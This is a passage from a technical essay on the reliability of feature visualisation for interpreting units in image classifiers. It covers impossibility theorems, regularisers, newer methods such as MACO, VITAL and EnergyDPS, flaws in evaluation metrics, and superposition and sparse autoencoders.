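| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate, L | No, apart from an extreme case | Only if L is small |
| Its function consists of straight or flat pieces | No | No |
| Its activation only rises, or only falls, as the inputs rise | No | No |
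| Its function is convex | No | No |
| It computes a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It computes a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| Its activation is always the same | Yes | Yes |

The assumption in the training row is weaker than it sounds. A function counts as trained if there is some distribution of images and labels for which no other function would have a lower average error. The proof constructs such a distribution by making every possible image x equally likely and setting its label to 1 with probability f(x). This works for a huge variety of functions, so the assumption excludes almost nothing, and it has little to do with photographs or gradient descent.

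A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph. Requiring convexity excludes g and one of the bent lines, but Geirhos and colleagues prove that an error of at least a quarter of the range is still unavoidable. The error can be larger. The functions x and x¹⁰⁰ are both convex and share a visualisation, but at x = 0.95 their values are 0.95 and 0.006, so every decoder errs by at least 0.47 on one of them.

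The failure for weighted sums is perhaps the most surprising, because these are the simplest units of all. The two-pixel unit 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ has its maximum, 0.8, at (1, 0) and its minimum, −0.6, at (0, 1). (These activations go below zero, but rescaling them would change nothing.) Two other units have the same extremes in the same places:

1.3x₁ − 0.1x₂ − 0.5

0.1x₁ − 1.3x₂ + 0.7

If both pixels are white, the first unit gives 0.7 and the second gives −0.5. The first depends almost entirely on the left pixel and the second almost entirely on the right one, but an interpreter can't tell them apart from the four items. An interpreter who also knew that the unit adds no constant could work out both weights exactly. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a regulariser might also make such units recoverable. This fits the earlier case, where fixing the image's norm returned a copy of the weights.

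Collecting more extremes does not solve the problem in general, because two piecewise linear functions can share their ten highest points and still behave very differently near them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore think their theorems extend to dataset examples, which are also just a few points of high activation.

### How much a limit on the slope helps

A function has a slope bound of L if moving from x to x′ never changes its value by more than L times the distance between them. The one-pixel unit from earlier has an activation of 0 at black and 1 at white, which are a distance of 1 apart. If L = 1, the activation can only get from 0 to 1 by rising at a constant slope of 1, so f(x) = x and the visualisation gives the whole function. This is the extreme case in the table.

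If L = 1.5, mid-grey is 0.5 away from both ends, so the activation there, f(0.5), can be at most 0.75 above 0 and at most 0.75 below 1, which puts it between 0.25 and 0.75. If L is 2 or more, f(0.5) can be anything from 0 to 1. The steepest slope of the bent lines in the proof is exactly 2.

Even when a bound doesn't determine whether mid-range brightnesses give an activation nearer the minimum or the maximum, it does so for brightnesses within 1/(2L) of either extreme. With L = 1.5, every brightness below one third gives an activation nearer the minimum, and every brightness above two thirds gives one nearer the maximum. With L = 10, that distance is 0.05.

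A slope bound helps much less with real images. Geirhos and colleagues measure the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one of their 150,528 numbers. No two images are then more than 1 apart, so a unit whose activation runs from 0 to 1 must have an L of at least 1, and the settled zone around each extreme reaches no further than 0.5. Almost any photograph will differ from a synthesised image by more than 0.5 in at least one number, and for such photographs the bound can't guarantee even which extreme the activation is nearer. A different measure of distance might do better, but the interpreter would still have to know the bound.

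The guarantee depends on the steepest slope the function could have, which is usually unknown. *LipsFormer* (2023), which proposes a transformer with a controlled slope, notes that current networks rarely have a finite bound if any component lacks one, and that the exact value is hard to calculate even when it exists. Multiplying the bounds of the separate layers gives an upper limit, but this can be enormous. If each of 22 layers could double a difference, the limit would be over four million. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) states that the attention layers of a transformer have no theoretical upper limit, and therefore gives only lower and average estimates for a vision transformer. A lower estimate can't support the guarantee, because the steepest slope could be greater.

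### Shared pictures and changed pictures

The theorems concern units that share a picture but behave differently. Geirhos and colleagues' formula for an unreliable method describes the same situation.

Almost any summary is unreliable by this standard. Many units that behave differently have the same average activation over a million photographs, but that doesn't make the average worthless. A picture that is unreliable in this sense leaves something out. How much this matters depends on what the interpreter wanted to know and on how much units with the same picture differ.

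Their verbal definition describes the reverse, in which the picture changes but the behaviour on relevant data stays the same. If "behaviour" covered every possible input, this could not happen with an exact search, because identical functions have identical maxima. It can happen when the relevant data are only part of what the search can reach. Suppose that natural inputs to the one-pixel unit all lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Two units can agree on all of these inputs even though one peaks at 0 and the other at 1, so one picture is black and the other white. The feather unit whose picture shows a donut is an example from a full-sized network.

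When two units share the same picture, the interpreter has too little information but can get more, for instance by trying grey pixels. A picture that changes while the unit's behaviour on photographs stays the same is a more serious problem for a claim about what the unit responds to. Such a picture depends on inputs outside the natural range, so interpreting it more skilfully would not make it evidence about photographs.

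### Are these only worst cases?

Training does not pick functions at random, so a researcher might reasonably ignore a theorem about every function a network could compute. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes a family of theories on which networks learn simple functions first and add complexity only as far as the data require. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training method.)

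Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured a preference for simple functions in networks small enough to analyse. Each network took in seven yes-or-no values and gave one yes-or-no answer, so there were 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. When the researchers set the weights at random 100 million times, functions with short descriptions came up far more often than complicated ones. They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test half. The trained networks did much better, as long as the function they had to learn was simple. The peer-reviewed version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), attributes the success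 of deep networks to this preference together with structure in the data.

Geirhos and colleagues anticipated the objection that they were "cherry-picking" convoluted functions that gradient descent would never learn. They reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions and easily extend to a large family. The one-pixel unit supports this reply. The functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ are the same curve, with one turned upside down and back to front, so a preference for simplicity gives no obvious reason to expect one rather than the other. An interpreter who assumed the simplest function, a straight line, would be wrong by about 0.5 at mid-grey for either.

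Something else has to favour one of the two, probably the training data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) makes a similar point about learning in general, that a bias towards simplicity leads to good predictions only if simple functions describe the data. Geirhos and colleagues concede that training data could make their counterexamples more or less likely, but they leave the question open.

In some experiments, people used feature visualisations to judge which of two photographs activates a unit strongly, and did better than chance. One proposed explanation is that their way of interpreting the pictures happened to suit those units. For every unit that a way of interpreting the pictures gets right, there is another with the same picture that it gets wrong, and the observer has no known way of telling in advance which kind of unit it is.

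This is correct as mathematics, but it matters in practice only if training produces the other unit. A similar theorem applies to learning. Mingard and colleagues note that, averaged over all the functions a network might have to learn, every learner performs equally badly, including one that guesses. Networks still classify new photographs well because the functions people ask them to learn are a very special selection. The lack of a worst-case guarantee therefore doesn't show that a picture gives no understanding of a unit, just as it doesn't show that a trained network can't classify new photographs. People believe networks can do this because they have tested them on photographs kept out of training, and predictions from feature visualisations need to be tested in the same way.

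I think the theorems show more than that strange exceptions exist, but they don't show that pictures are uninformative. They put the burden of proof on the interpreter. Anyone who uses a unit's picture to predict its response to photographs is relying on some fact about trained networks, and should be able to state that fact or show that such predictions usually succeed.

### What an average-case result would need

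An average-case result would replace "for any unit" with "for the units that training tends to produce". Suppose 90% of trained one-pixel units with a white picture compute x¹⁰ and the other 10% compute 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰. An interpreter who says that mid-grey leaves the unit nearer its minimum than its maximum would then be right 90% of the time. Theorem 2 holds with this split and would also hold with an even one.

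The quantity to calculate is a decoder's average error over two distributions:

average error = E_f E_x |f(x) − D(Φ)(x)|

E_f is an average over the trained units that have the visualisation Φ, each weighted by how often training produces it, and E_x is an average over natural images. The result would also need to be compared with that of a decoder that never sees the picture. If a unit is inactive for 95% of photographs, such a decoder can be right at least 95% of the time by always answering "nearer the minimum".

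The distribution over units is the hard part. Mingard and colleagues could define the probability that training ends at a given function, and estimate it by training a network from 1000 random starting points, because a function in their system is a list of 128 answers. They also had labels for these answers, which were the outputs of whole networks. A unit in the middle of an image classifier has 150,528 inputs and no label, and what it computes depends on what the units around it have learned. Geirhos and colleagues expect that anyone who understood this distribution well enough would settle "some very large open problems in learning theory along the way". It is much more practical to estimate the average error by experiment on a sample of units, though the estimate holds only for networks and images like those in the sample.

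### Changing the method or the network

Geirhos and colleagues think researchers could get better guarantees either by abandoning the search for a maximum or by building networks whose structure is known to be simpler.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* takes up the first of these. In place of one extreme image, it proposes samples from a whole distribution:

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

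Here p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is the unit's activation, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. When β is 0, the samples are ordinary natural images. As β rises, images that activate the unit become more common. This distribution is the closest to that of natural images among all those that reach a chosen average activation, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

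Such samples can separate units that have the same maximum. If p makes all brightnesses of the one-pixel image equally likely and β is 5, a white pixel is about 148 times as likely to be sampled as a mid-grey one for x¹⁰, whereas the two are almost equally likely for 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰. An interpreter could tell the two units apart from a modest number of samples. However, the method needs a model of natural images to supply p, and any error in that model affects the samples.

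Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people find feature visualisations more useful for units that are closer to linear. If a unit computes a weighted sum, the gradient is the same everywhere and the search never changes direction, so they used changes of direction to measure non-linearity. For each of 84 units in InceptionV1, they started from 20 photographs that activated it strongly, ran the search for 512 steps, and recorded the angle between each gradient and the next. They compared the average angles with scores from an earlier experiment, which had measured how well people could use feature visualisations to tell strongly activating images from weakly activating ones.

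Over the first couple of steps, units with smaller angles had better scores. The rank correlation was −0.36 (p = 0.001), which accounts for about 13% of the variation in the rankings, and it weakened when the researchers included later steps. They also tried a more global measure, the distance between the search's path and a straight line from start to finish, and found no relationship (a correlation of 0.02). Testing two measures and many path lengths made it more likely that they would find one good correlation by chance, and they describe the evidence as very preliminary.

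It is also unclear whether the theorems predict this correlation. Geirhos and colleagues present it as a test of the idea that simpler functions are easier to interpret, but their table gives no guarantee for a perfectly linear unit with more than one input. If people do understand the more linear units better, this may be because a unit with a steady gradient near photographs responds similarly to photographs and to the synthesised image. The angles at the start of the search were measured close to photographs, which would fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

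## Checking what the method put into the picture

Before testing a prediction based on a picture, an interpreter should find out how much of the picture depends on the unit and how much on the way the researcher ran the search. The two-pixel unit, 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂, shows how large the method's share can be. Here are the pictures it gives under six constraints, all simplified versions of ones that researchers use on real networks:

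| Constraint | Picture (left, right) | Appearance | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels stay between 0 and 1 | (1, 0) | White beside black | 0.80 |
| Same limits, with a penalty of half the sum of the squared pixel values | (0.8, 0) | Light grey beside black | 0.64 |
| Same limits, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the pixels | (1, 0.7) | White beside light grey | 0.38 |
| Same limits, with the activation averaged over the image and its mirror image | (1, 1) | Both white | 0.20 |
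| Same limits, and both pixels must be equal | (1, 1) | Both white | 0.20 |
| Contrast and total brightness fixed at their averages for photographs | (0.55, 0.45) | Two mid-greys, the left slightly lighter | 0.17 |

Each picture is the correct solution to the problem the researcher set, but a reader who doesn't know the constraint could conclude that the unit responds to strong contrast, weak contrast or plain brightness.

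### The choices in an ordinary search

A researcher who shows the result of one search assumes that other starting noise would have produced a similar image. *Feature Visualization* describes earlier work by Nguyen, Yosinski and colleagues, who started from varied photographs to bring out different aspects of a unit, with limited success. Some of the variety in their results may come from the photographs.

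The program also needs a way to describe the image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and Olah and colleagues had their program adjust the waves instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here z is the list of numbers that the program adjusts, w multiplies each of them by a weight that is larger for coarse waves, and F⁻¹ (the inverse Fourier transform) turns the result into pixels. The weighting leaves the maxima in place but changes the direction in which the search starts, and therefore which maximum it reaches. The activation of the two-pixel unit equals 0.1 times the sum of the pixels plus 0.7 times their difference, so an ordinary search changes the difference seven times as fast as the sum. If the researcher scales the sum up by ten, the sum changes about 14 times as fast as the difference, and a search that stops early gives two nearly equal bright pixels. Olah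 and colleagues could not tell whether their version only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Their images were still improving when they stopped the search, so the number of steps also affects the picture.

To suppress noise, they also moved the image slightly before each step. They shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The program then maximises an average over these transformations, written τ:

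x* = arg max E_τ f(τ(x))

This assumes that small movements don't change how the unit responds, which is plausible for objects in photographs. But a unit can depend on exact position. The two-pixel unit does, and averaging over the mirror image removes its contrast completely.

A researcher who uses a smoothness penalty assumes that neighbouring pixels should be similar. The table uses a penalty weight of 1. At 0.3 the picture is still white beside black, and at 3 the pixel values are (1, 0.9), so the researcher largely determines the contrast by choosing the weight. On a real network these penalties remove genuine edges along with the noise. Blurring the image at each step has much the same effect.

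Olah and colleagues used a diversity term to make several images of the same unit differ from one another. They summarised each image by how strongly each pair of channels is active together, then subtracted the similarity between these summaries from the objective. This assumes that the unit responds to more than one thing.

### Regularisers as assumptions about images

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a useful way to see what a penalty assumes. The image that maximises f(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

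exp(f(x)) × exp(−λR(x))

The second factor acts as a prior, meaning that it specifies which images are likely before anyone considers the unit. For the squared-pixel penalty with λ = 0.5, this prior is a normal distribution centred on black, with each pixel independent of its neighbours, which describes photographs poorly.

A learned generator provides a much better prior. *Feature Visualization* describes a method that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2016, in which a network G, trained on existing images, turns a list of numbers z into a realistic picture. The program searches over z instead of over pixels:

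z* = arg max f(G(z)), x* = G(z*)

The result can contain only what G can produce. A generator trained on photographs in which neighbouring pixels are always equal would give the white picture in the fifth row of the table. That picture is accurate for such photographs, because the unit responds only to their brightness. But it does not show the negative weight, and the unit 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ would have the same picture.

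If the generator is too restrictive, a low activation may reveal the problem. DEXTER, a recent method, searches over text prompts for an image generator. *A Distributional View* tested it on one direction in DINOv3, a large vision network. DEXTER's best image had an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

A high activation does not show where the visible content came from, however. In another experiment, the same researchers rewarded both the activation of a DINOv3 direction and the image's match with a written description of a great white shark. Across four images with activations between 16.1 and 17.7, the match with the description rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the visible content changed drastically. Rewarding closeness to a chosen photograph gave a similar result. Quite different pictures can therefore activate a unit about equally, and the rest of the objective helps determine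 which one is produced. The researchers added the shark on purpose, but a generator's bias toward certain images can influence the result in the same way without anyone intending it.

### Three newer methods

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wanted legible pictures of large networks without a learned generator. They had noticed that Olah and colleagues' method, applied to a vision transformer, gave images with far more fine detail than photographs have. In their method, MACO, each wave keeps a fixed magnitude (its strength), and the program adjusts only the phase (its position):

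φ* = arg max E_τ f(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))

r is the list of average magnitudes over a collection of photographs, and φ is the list of phases. Fel and colleagues chose to free the phases because people recognise objects mainly from phase. There is no λ to set, and the only transformations are added noise and random crops.

The photographs still affect the picture. In the two-pixel case, the magnitudes are the sizes of the sum and the difference of the pixel values. If these average 1 and 0.1 across the photographs, the unit determines only which pixel is lighter. The unit 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, which responds to brightness in both pixels, therefore gives the same picture as 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. On a real network the phases carry far more information than this, but the balance between coarse and fine detail in a MACO picture still comes from the photographs.

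*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs, usually 50. It does this instead of maximising the activation. Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations (2, 0, 3, 1), and the sorted activations of the references average (0, 0, 1, 5). The program assigns the highest reference value to the position with the highest activation, the second highest to the next, and so on, so the target is (1, 0, 5, 0). The loss for this channel is the mean squared difference, 1.5. Matching the distribution discourages patterns that repeat all over the image, because they would make too many positions active. The method leaves the spatial arrangement fairly free, and Görgün and colleagues report lost local detail and unrealistic structure in a picture of a Persian cat.

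For a unit in a middle layer, the references are the patches of photographs that activate it most. The program also multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the chosen unit. For a class, the references are random photographs with that label, and the standard version uses no relevance scores. The loss then covers only layers before the output, so scrambling the class unit's own weights would not change the picture. When Görgün and colleagues added relevance scores for the class "agaric", a mushroom, the picture concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spore print. They describe the choice of whether to use the scores as a trade-off between helping people and being faithful to the network's reasoning.

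The KL-minimal method of May 2026, called EnergyDPS, draws samples from the distribution q(x) described earlier, in which images that activate the unit become more common as β rises. Its model of natural images is a diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing noise in steps. At each step EnergyDPS adds a small change to raise the activation. Each step of exact sampling would need a correction that nobody can compute, so the method uses an approximation. The researcher's choice of β can change what the picture shows. For one direction in DINOv3, samples with low activations showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, while samples with high activations showed a tennis ball.

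Each of these methods makes the picture easier to recognise by requiring it to resemble photographs, but this lowers the activation. Fel and colleagues measured this trade-off for MACO on one vision transformer. When they removed the crops and the noise, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images moved further from photographs of the class.

### What the published scores measure

A picture can score well because people or other networks recognise something in it (legibility), or because it gives correct information about the unit (faithfulness). Most published measures test legibility.

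| Measure | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from photographs (FID, lower is closer) | MACO 231, Olah and colleagues' method 250 (one transformer); VITAL 59, MACO 361 (ResNet50) | Resemblance to photographs |
| Six other classifiers recognise the class | MACO 64–96%, Olah and colleagues' method 25–61% | Legibility to networks |
| CLIP, a network trained on images and text, picks the right class name | VITAL 67%, MACO 13%, photographs 69% | Legibility to a network |
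| The network itself picks the right class | VITAL 99.9%, MACO 29% | Activation, relative to other classes |
| Share of comparisons in which the picture activates a middle-layer unit more than one of its top photographs | VITAL 0.56, MACO 0.26 | Activation |
| Automatic image quality (QualiCLIP), at similar activations | EnergyDPS 0.58, MACO 0.42 | Legibility |
| Raters judge how clearly four images share a concept, from 1 to 4 | EnergyDPS about 2.9, MACO about 2 | Legibility to people |
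| People predict which of two partly covered photographs the unit prefers | Odds of a correct answer 2 to 2.5 times higher with MACO than with no pictures | Response to photographs |

FID compares two sets of images by their average features and by how those features vary. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to what VITAL optimises, so a good score was to be expected. Their 58-person study has a similar problem. In one part, participants rated how well a picture of a middle-layer unit matched the photographs that activate the unit most, and VITAL had built its picture from photographs chosen the same way.

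VITAL's strong result with CLIP depends on the reference images. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while the network still classified 99.9% of the pictures correctly. The network's accuracy therefore did not reveal the change in the pictures' content. It is a weak test in any case, because an illegible image full of noise can pass it too.

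The comparison with top photographs is more demanding, and MACO's pictures beat the photographs only about a quarter of the time. This is odd, because a method designed to raise the activation should beat them easily. The search may have been poorly tuned for these units. There are other signs that the baselines are not comparable. Fel and colleagues found that six other classifiers recognised 82–97% of MACO pictures made from a ResNetV2, but Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet50, from the same family, recognised only 29% of the MACO pictures made from it. The figure was 2% at a higher resolution, which they thought made the pictures easier for people to read. *A Distributional View* describes its own "MACO" as adjusting pixels directly, which is not the method that Fel and colleagues published. Differences in settings may therefore explain part of a large gap between a new method and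 MACO.

The comparison of EnergyDPS with MACO sensibly keeps the activation roughly equal, at about 16 for both methods over 100 randomly chosen directions. But the quality scores and ratings don't depend on the unit, so a method that drew the same clear tennis ball for every unit would do very well on them. The raters, four people and two language models, also disagreed about the size of the improvement. One person gave MACO an average of 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57.

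Fel and colleagues' experiment with people comes closest to testing a response claim. Their 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and guessed which one the unit responded to more strongly. Pictures made with Olah and colleagues' method gave no significant advantage over seeing no pictures. Pictures made with MACO did help, which is real evidence, but all the units were class outputs, such as peacock and broccoli. Anyone who recognises a peacock can guess that covering it lowers the peacock score, so for these units a legible picture is almost bound to help. For a middle-layer unit, which has no label, a legible picture may not help. Görgün and colleagues included nine middle-layer units in a similar test with 42 people, who were right 95% of the time with VITAL and 89% with MACO. They report no group without pictures, which matters because in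 a pilot for Fel and colleagues' study, people who saw no pictures were right 83% of the time until the researchers made the task harder.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realistic images need not explain a network well, and that revealing a spurious feature may require a picture unlike any photograph, which would score badly on their metrics.

### Adjusting the method until the picture looks meaningful

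Researchers choose all these settings by looking at the results. In an essay for the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, Crook calls this "iterative tweaking" and points out that it happens at two levels. The program adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and the researchers adjust the program, keeping changes that make the pictures more intelligible.

Crook compares this with a psychologist who tries several analyses and publishes the one that gives a significant result. The network corresponds to the data, the visualisation procedure corresponds to the analysis, and the researchers' sense that a picture is intelligible serves as the significance threshold. Researchers who chose a procedure because it produces intelligible pictures can't cite those pictures as evidence that the network has learned intelligible features. Crook also objects to treating the fine patterns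 as noise, because nobody has conclusively shown that classifiers make no use of such patterns in real photographs.

The noisy, unregularised picture is arguably no more natural than the clean one, because its checkerboard patterns come partly from using gradients to search. This is a good reason not to assume it shows what the unit truly responds to most. The patterns are still relevant, because they do activate the unit, however they were found.

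Researchers in other sciences also tune their instruments. Crook accepts that all research involves some tweaking, and sees no harm in exploration that researchers label as such. But someone adjusting a microscope can check it on a slide ruled with lines of known spacing. For feature visualisation, the equivalent would be a unit whose behaviour is known independently, such as one that a researcher has built into a network. A researcher could tune the method on such units, freeze the settings and then apply it to unknown units. If the pictures of the unknown units were also intelligible, this could not be because the method had been tuned on them, although a strong prior could still explain it.

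### A procedure for varying the settings

An interpreter who has one picture and access to the network can check much of this directly by making variants of the picture. Görgün and colleagues needed about 25 seconds for each MACO picture, so 30 variants would take less than 15 minutes.

1. Write down what seems to matter in the original picture, for example "fur-like texture" and "eyes", before making any more.
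2. Run the method without the unit. With EnergyDPS this means setting β to 0, and with other methods it can mean using an untrained copy of the network. If eyes still appear, the method can produce them by itself.
3. Change one thing at a time and keep the rest fixed. Use at least ten new starting images. Halve and double each penalty, then remove it. Do the same with the range of shifts and rotations, and with the number of steps. Take MACO's magnitudes or VITAL's references from different photographs, and replace a generator with one trained on other images.
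4. Feed every finished picture back into the network, without the random shifts, and record the activation next to that of the unit's top photographs. A pattern that persists only in weakly activating pictures is poor evidence.
5. Ask someone who doesn't know the unit or the settings to record which of the listed properties each picture has.

For channel 143, the fur-like texture might appear in 28 of 30 pictures and eyes in only nine. The eyes would then be a poor basis for a claim about the channel. They might still reflect something real, since a unit can respond to more than one kind of thing. The settings that produced them would be the ones to examine next.

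Persistence can also mislead, because nearly all the usual regularisers suppress fine detail, and a smooth pattern may survive every change for that reason. It helps to include a method with a very different prior. In a test of this kind, *A Distributional View* replaced the diffusion model behind EnergyDPS with one trained only on faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and the paper concluded that an explanation holds only relative to the chosen prior. It did not report whether people would still have described each direction in the same way, which matters more to an interpreter than the quality score.

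Researchers should publish the network's weights, the objective, every setting, the random seeds and the activation each picture produced. *Feature Visualization* already lists its transformations and number of steps in full. Researchers should also publish the pictures they rejected and the reason for each rejection, because rejecting a picture that "looked like noise" affects the claim very differently from rejecting one that "showed eyes instead of fur".

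## Giving the feature a name

Suppose a researcher generates thirty variants of a picture under different settings, and all of them look like a dog's face and activate the unit more than any photograph does. If the researcher then captions them "dog-face detector", that label is a claim about what the unit represents, and it goes beyond both the pictures and the activation.

For the label to be right, the unit has to be a sensible thing to study, not an arbitrary piece of something larger, and it has to respond to only one kind of thing. The property that activates it has to be the one people mean by "dog's face", and its strongest response has to be typical of its other responses. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, reviewed several ways of finding concepts inside networks and argued that naming a concept always requires human interpretation.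 Feature visualisation spares the interpreter from comparing large sets of photographs, but the interpreter still has to decide what the picture means.

### Units that respond to several things

The mixed unit in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and cars is channel 55 in the seventh of InceptionV1's nine main blocks. In a 2020 passage quoted in the blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Olah and several co-authors held that a unit of this kind responds separately to the eyes and whiskers of cats, to furry legs and to the shiny fronts of cars, not to some subtle shared property that people overlook.

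A search for the image that most activates a unit can hide the fact that the unit responds to more than one kind of thing. Suppose a unit's activation reaches 10 on the best possible dog's face and 6 on the best possible car body. A successful search that returns one image will show the dog's face. But if the network handles ten times as many photographs of cars as of dogs, most of the photographs that activate the unit may show cars. In that case, the name "dog-face detector" would correctly describe the image that activates the unit most, but not most of the photographs that activate it.

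Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied units whose inputs look different but belong under one name. A classifier's "grocery store" output, for example, has to be high for rows of produce, for a scene with a cashier and for a shopfront seen from the car park. An ordinary search tends to mix these facets together. To separate them, Nguyen and colleagues grouped about 1300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters, using each photograph's activations in a late layer. They then started a search from the average of the 15 photographs nearest each cluster's centre. For "bell pepper" they got separate pictures of a single red pepper, several red ones, yellow ones and green ones on the plant. Two of the grocery-store pictures looked so much like fruit that the network's top labels for them were "custard apple" and "fig".

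They did the same for units in the hidden layers, using the 1000 validation photographs that activated each unit most. In the first two layers they noticed no distinct facets. Higher up, the facets differed in pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the type of object. However, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, so the method can't establish how many kinds of thing a unit responds to.

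Whether a unit counts as multifaceted or polysemantic also depends on the names available to the interpreter. Someone who saw the pictures of figs and of a shopfront without the label "grocery store" would probably call that output unit polysemantic. Units in the middle of a network have no labels, so a mixture that looks random may have a common theme that nobody has noticed.

### Neurons or directions

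Mixed units led many researchers to doubt that the neuron is the right thing to name. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space. In an invented layer with two neurons and three properties, dogs' faces could have the direction (0.87, 0.5), car bodies (−0.87, 0.5) and clocks (0, −1). The activation along a direction is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by the matching entry in the direction, or zero if that sum is negative.

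| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dog direction | Car direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Car body | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog's face and car body | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neuron 2 responds equally to dogs and cars, so a search on it would tend to put both in the picture. A search on the dog direction would leave the car out, because adding a car halves the activation. The two directions interfere only when a dog and a car appear together, so the arrangement works well if that is rare. It also scales, because a space with n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular.

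A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without anyone specifying them. In a common version, training minimises

‖a − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

Here a is the layer's list of activations, the dᵢ are the directions and the zᵢ are the amounts of each. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding a, and the second penalises the total amount used. Describing the dog's face above takes 0.87 of one neuron and 0.5 of the other, a total of 1.37, but only 1 of the dog direction. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) presents this approach as a promising alternative to single neurons in vision networks, because its directions seem to encode single visual patterns more consistently.

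Anyone who names one of these directions assumes that the autoencoder found the right ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training the same autoencoder twice on the same data from the same network may yield different concepts. It treats agreement between runs as necessary for claiming to have recovered a network's true features, because if two runs disagree, at least one has missed something.

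Runs disagree more about some directions than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared many runs and found that the directions that recur carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the network's predictions. The unstable directions matter little individually and respond mostly to rare surface patterns. They tend to lie in the same region of activation space from run to run, but each run divides that region differently. For example, two perpendicular axes span a plane, and so do the same axes turned by 45 degrees. If dogs' faces lie along one original axis and cars along the other, one of the turned axes responds equally to both. Two researchers could therefore publish different pictures from the same network without either having made a mistake in the search. A researcher who publishes a picture of an autoencoder's direction should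 at least report whether a second run produced nearly the same direction.

Even stable directions depend on how many the researcher asks for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) discuss feature splitting, in which different settings give a few broad features or many narrow ones, with no principled way to choose between them. They question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and the best way to divide up a network may likewise depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs or understand how it generalises. This answer works well when one decomposition has "dog" and another has separate breeds, since both can correctly describe the same photograph. It helps less with the turned axes, because whether the network represents dogs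 separately from cars then depends on which run the researcher happened to publish.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask more generally whether the field's own criteria guarantee a single explanation of a fixed network behaviour, much as a statistician asks whether data could determine a model's parameters even in principle. There is often no such guarantee for the name of a unit, even when everyone agrees on the unit.

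### Properties that occur together

*Feature Visualization* places photographs beside synthesised images for three channels and asks what each channel responds to. The photographs suggest baseballs, animal faces and clouds, while the synthesised images suggest stripes, snouts and fluffiness.

The synthesised image narrows the choice of name but does not settle it. A picture of a snout also contains a dark round spot, short fur and a particular curve, and the feature could be any of these. Räz gives the example of a unit that other researchers had matched with aeroplanes, in a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars. The network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. He connects this with W. V. O. Quine's indeterminacy of reference, the problem that pointing at something does not determine which of the things present a word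 refers to. More examples help only if some of them contain one candidate without the others.

Räz also draws on Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best explanation on a list can be false because the true one is missing. The argument clearly applies to programs that choose a unit's label from a fixed set of concepts. An interpreter looking at a picture has a longer list, but it still contains only what that person thinks of.

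His practical advice is to combine methods with different weaknesses, and to trust a concept more if several of them find it. He suggests pairing feature visualisation with a method that defines a concept through example photographs, since only feature visualisation depends on a search. The two methods may still share a weakness, because if fur and dogs' faces nearly always occur together in the photographs, both methods can confuse them. His other proposal, which deals with this problem more directly, is to build synthetic datasets with labels for intermediate properties, such as body parts and textures, as well as for the final classes. The difficulty, as he says, is finding a principled system for those labels.

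### Probes with a known target

Nobody knows the correct label for most units, so it is hard to tell how often pictures lead researchers to the wrong one. Concept probes make this easier because the researcher chooses the concept first. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether a photograph contains, say, a car. Its weights form a direction in activation space, and a researcher can synthesise an image for that direction just as for a unit.

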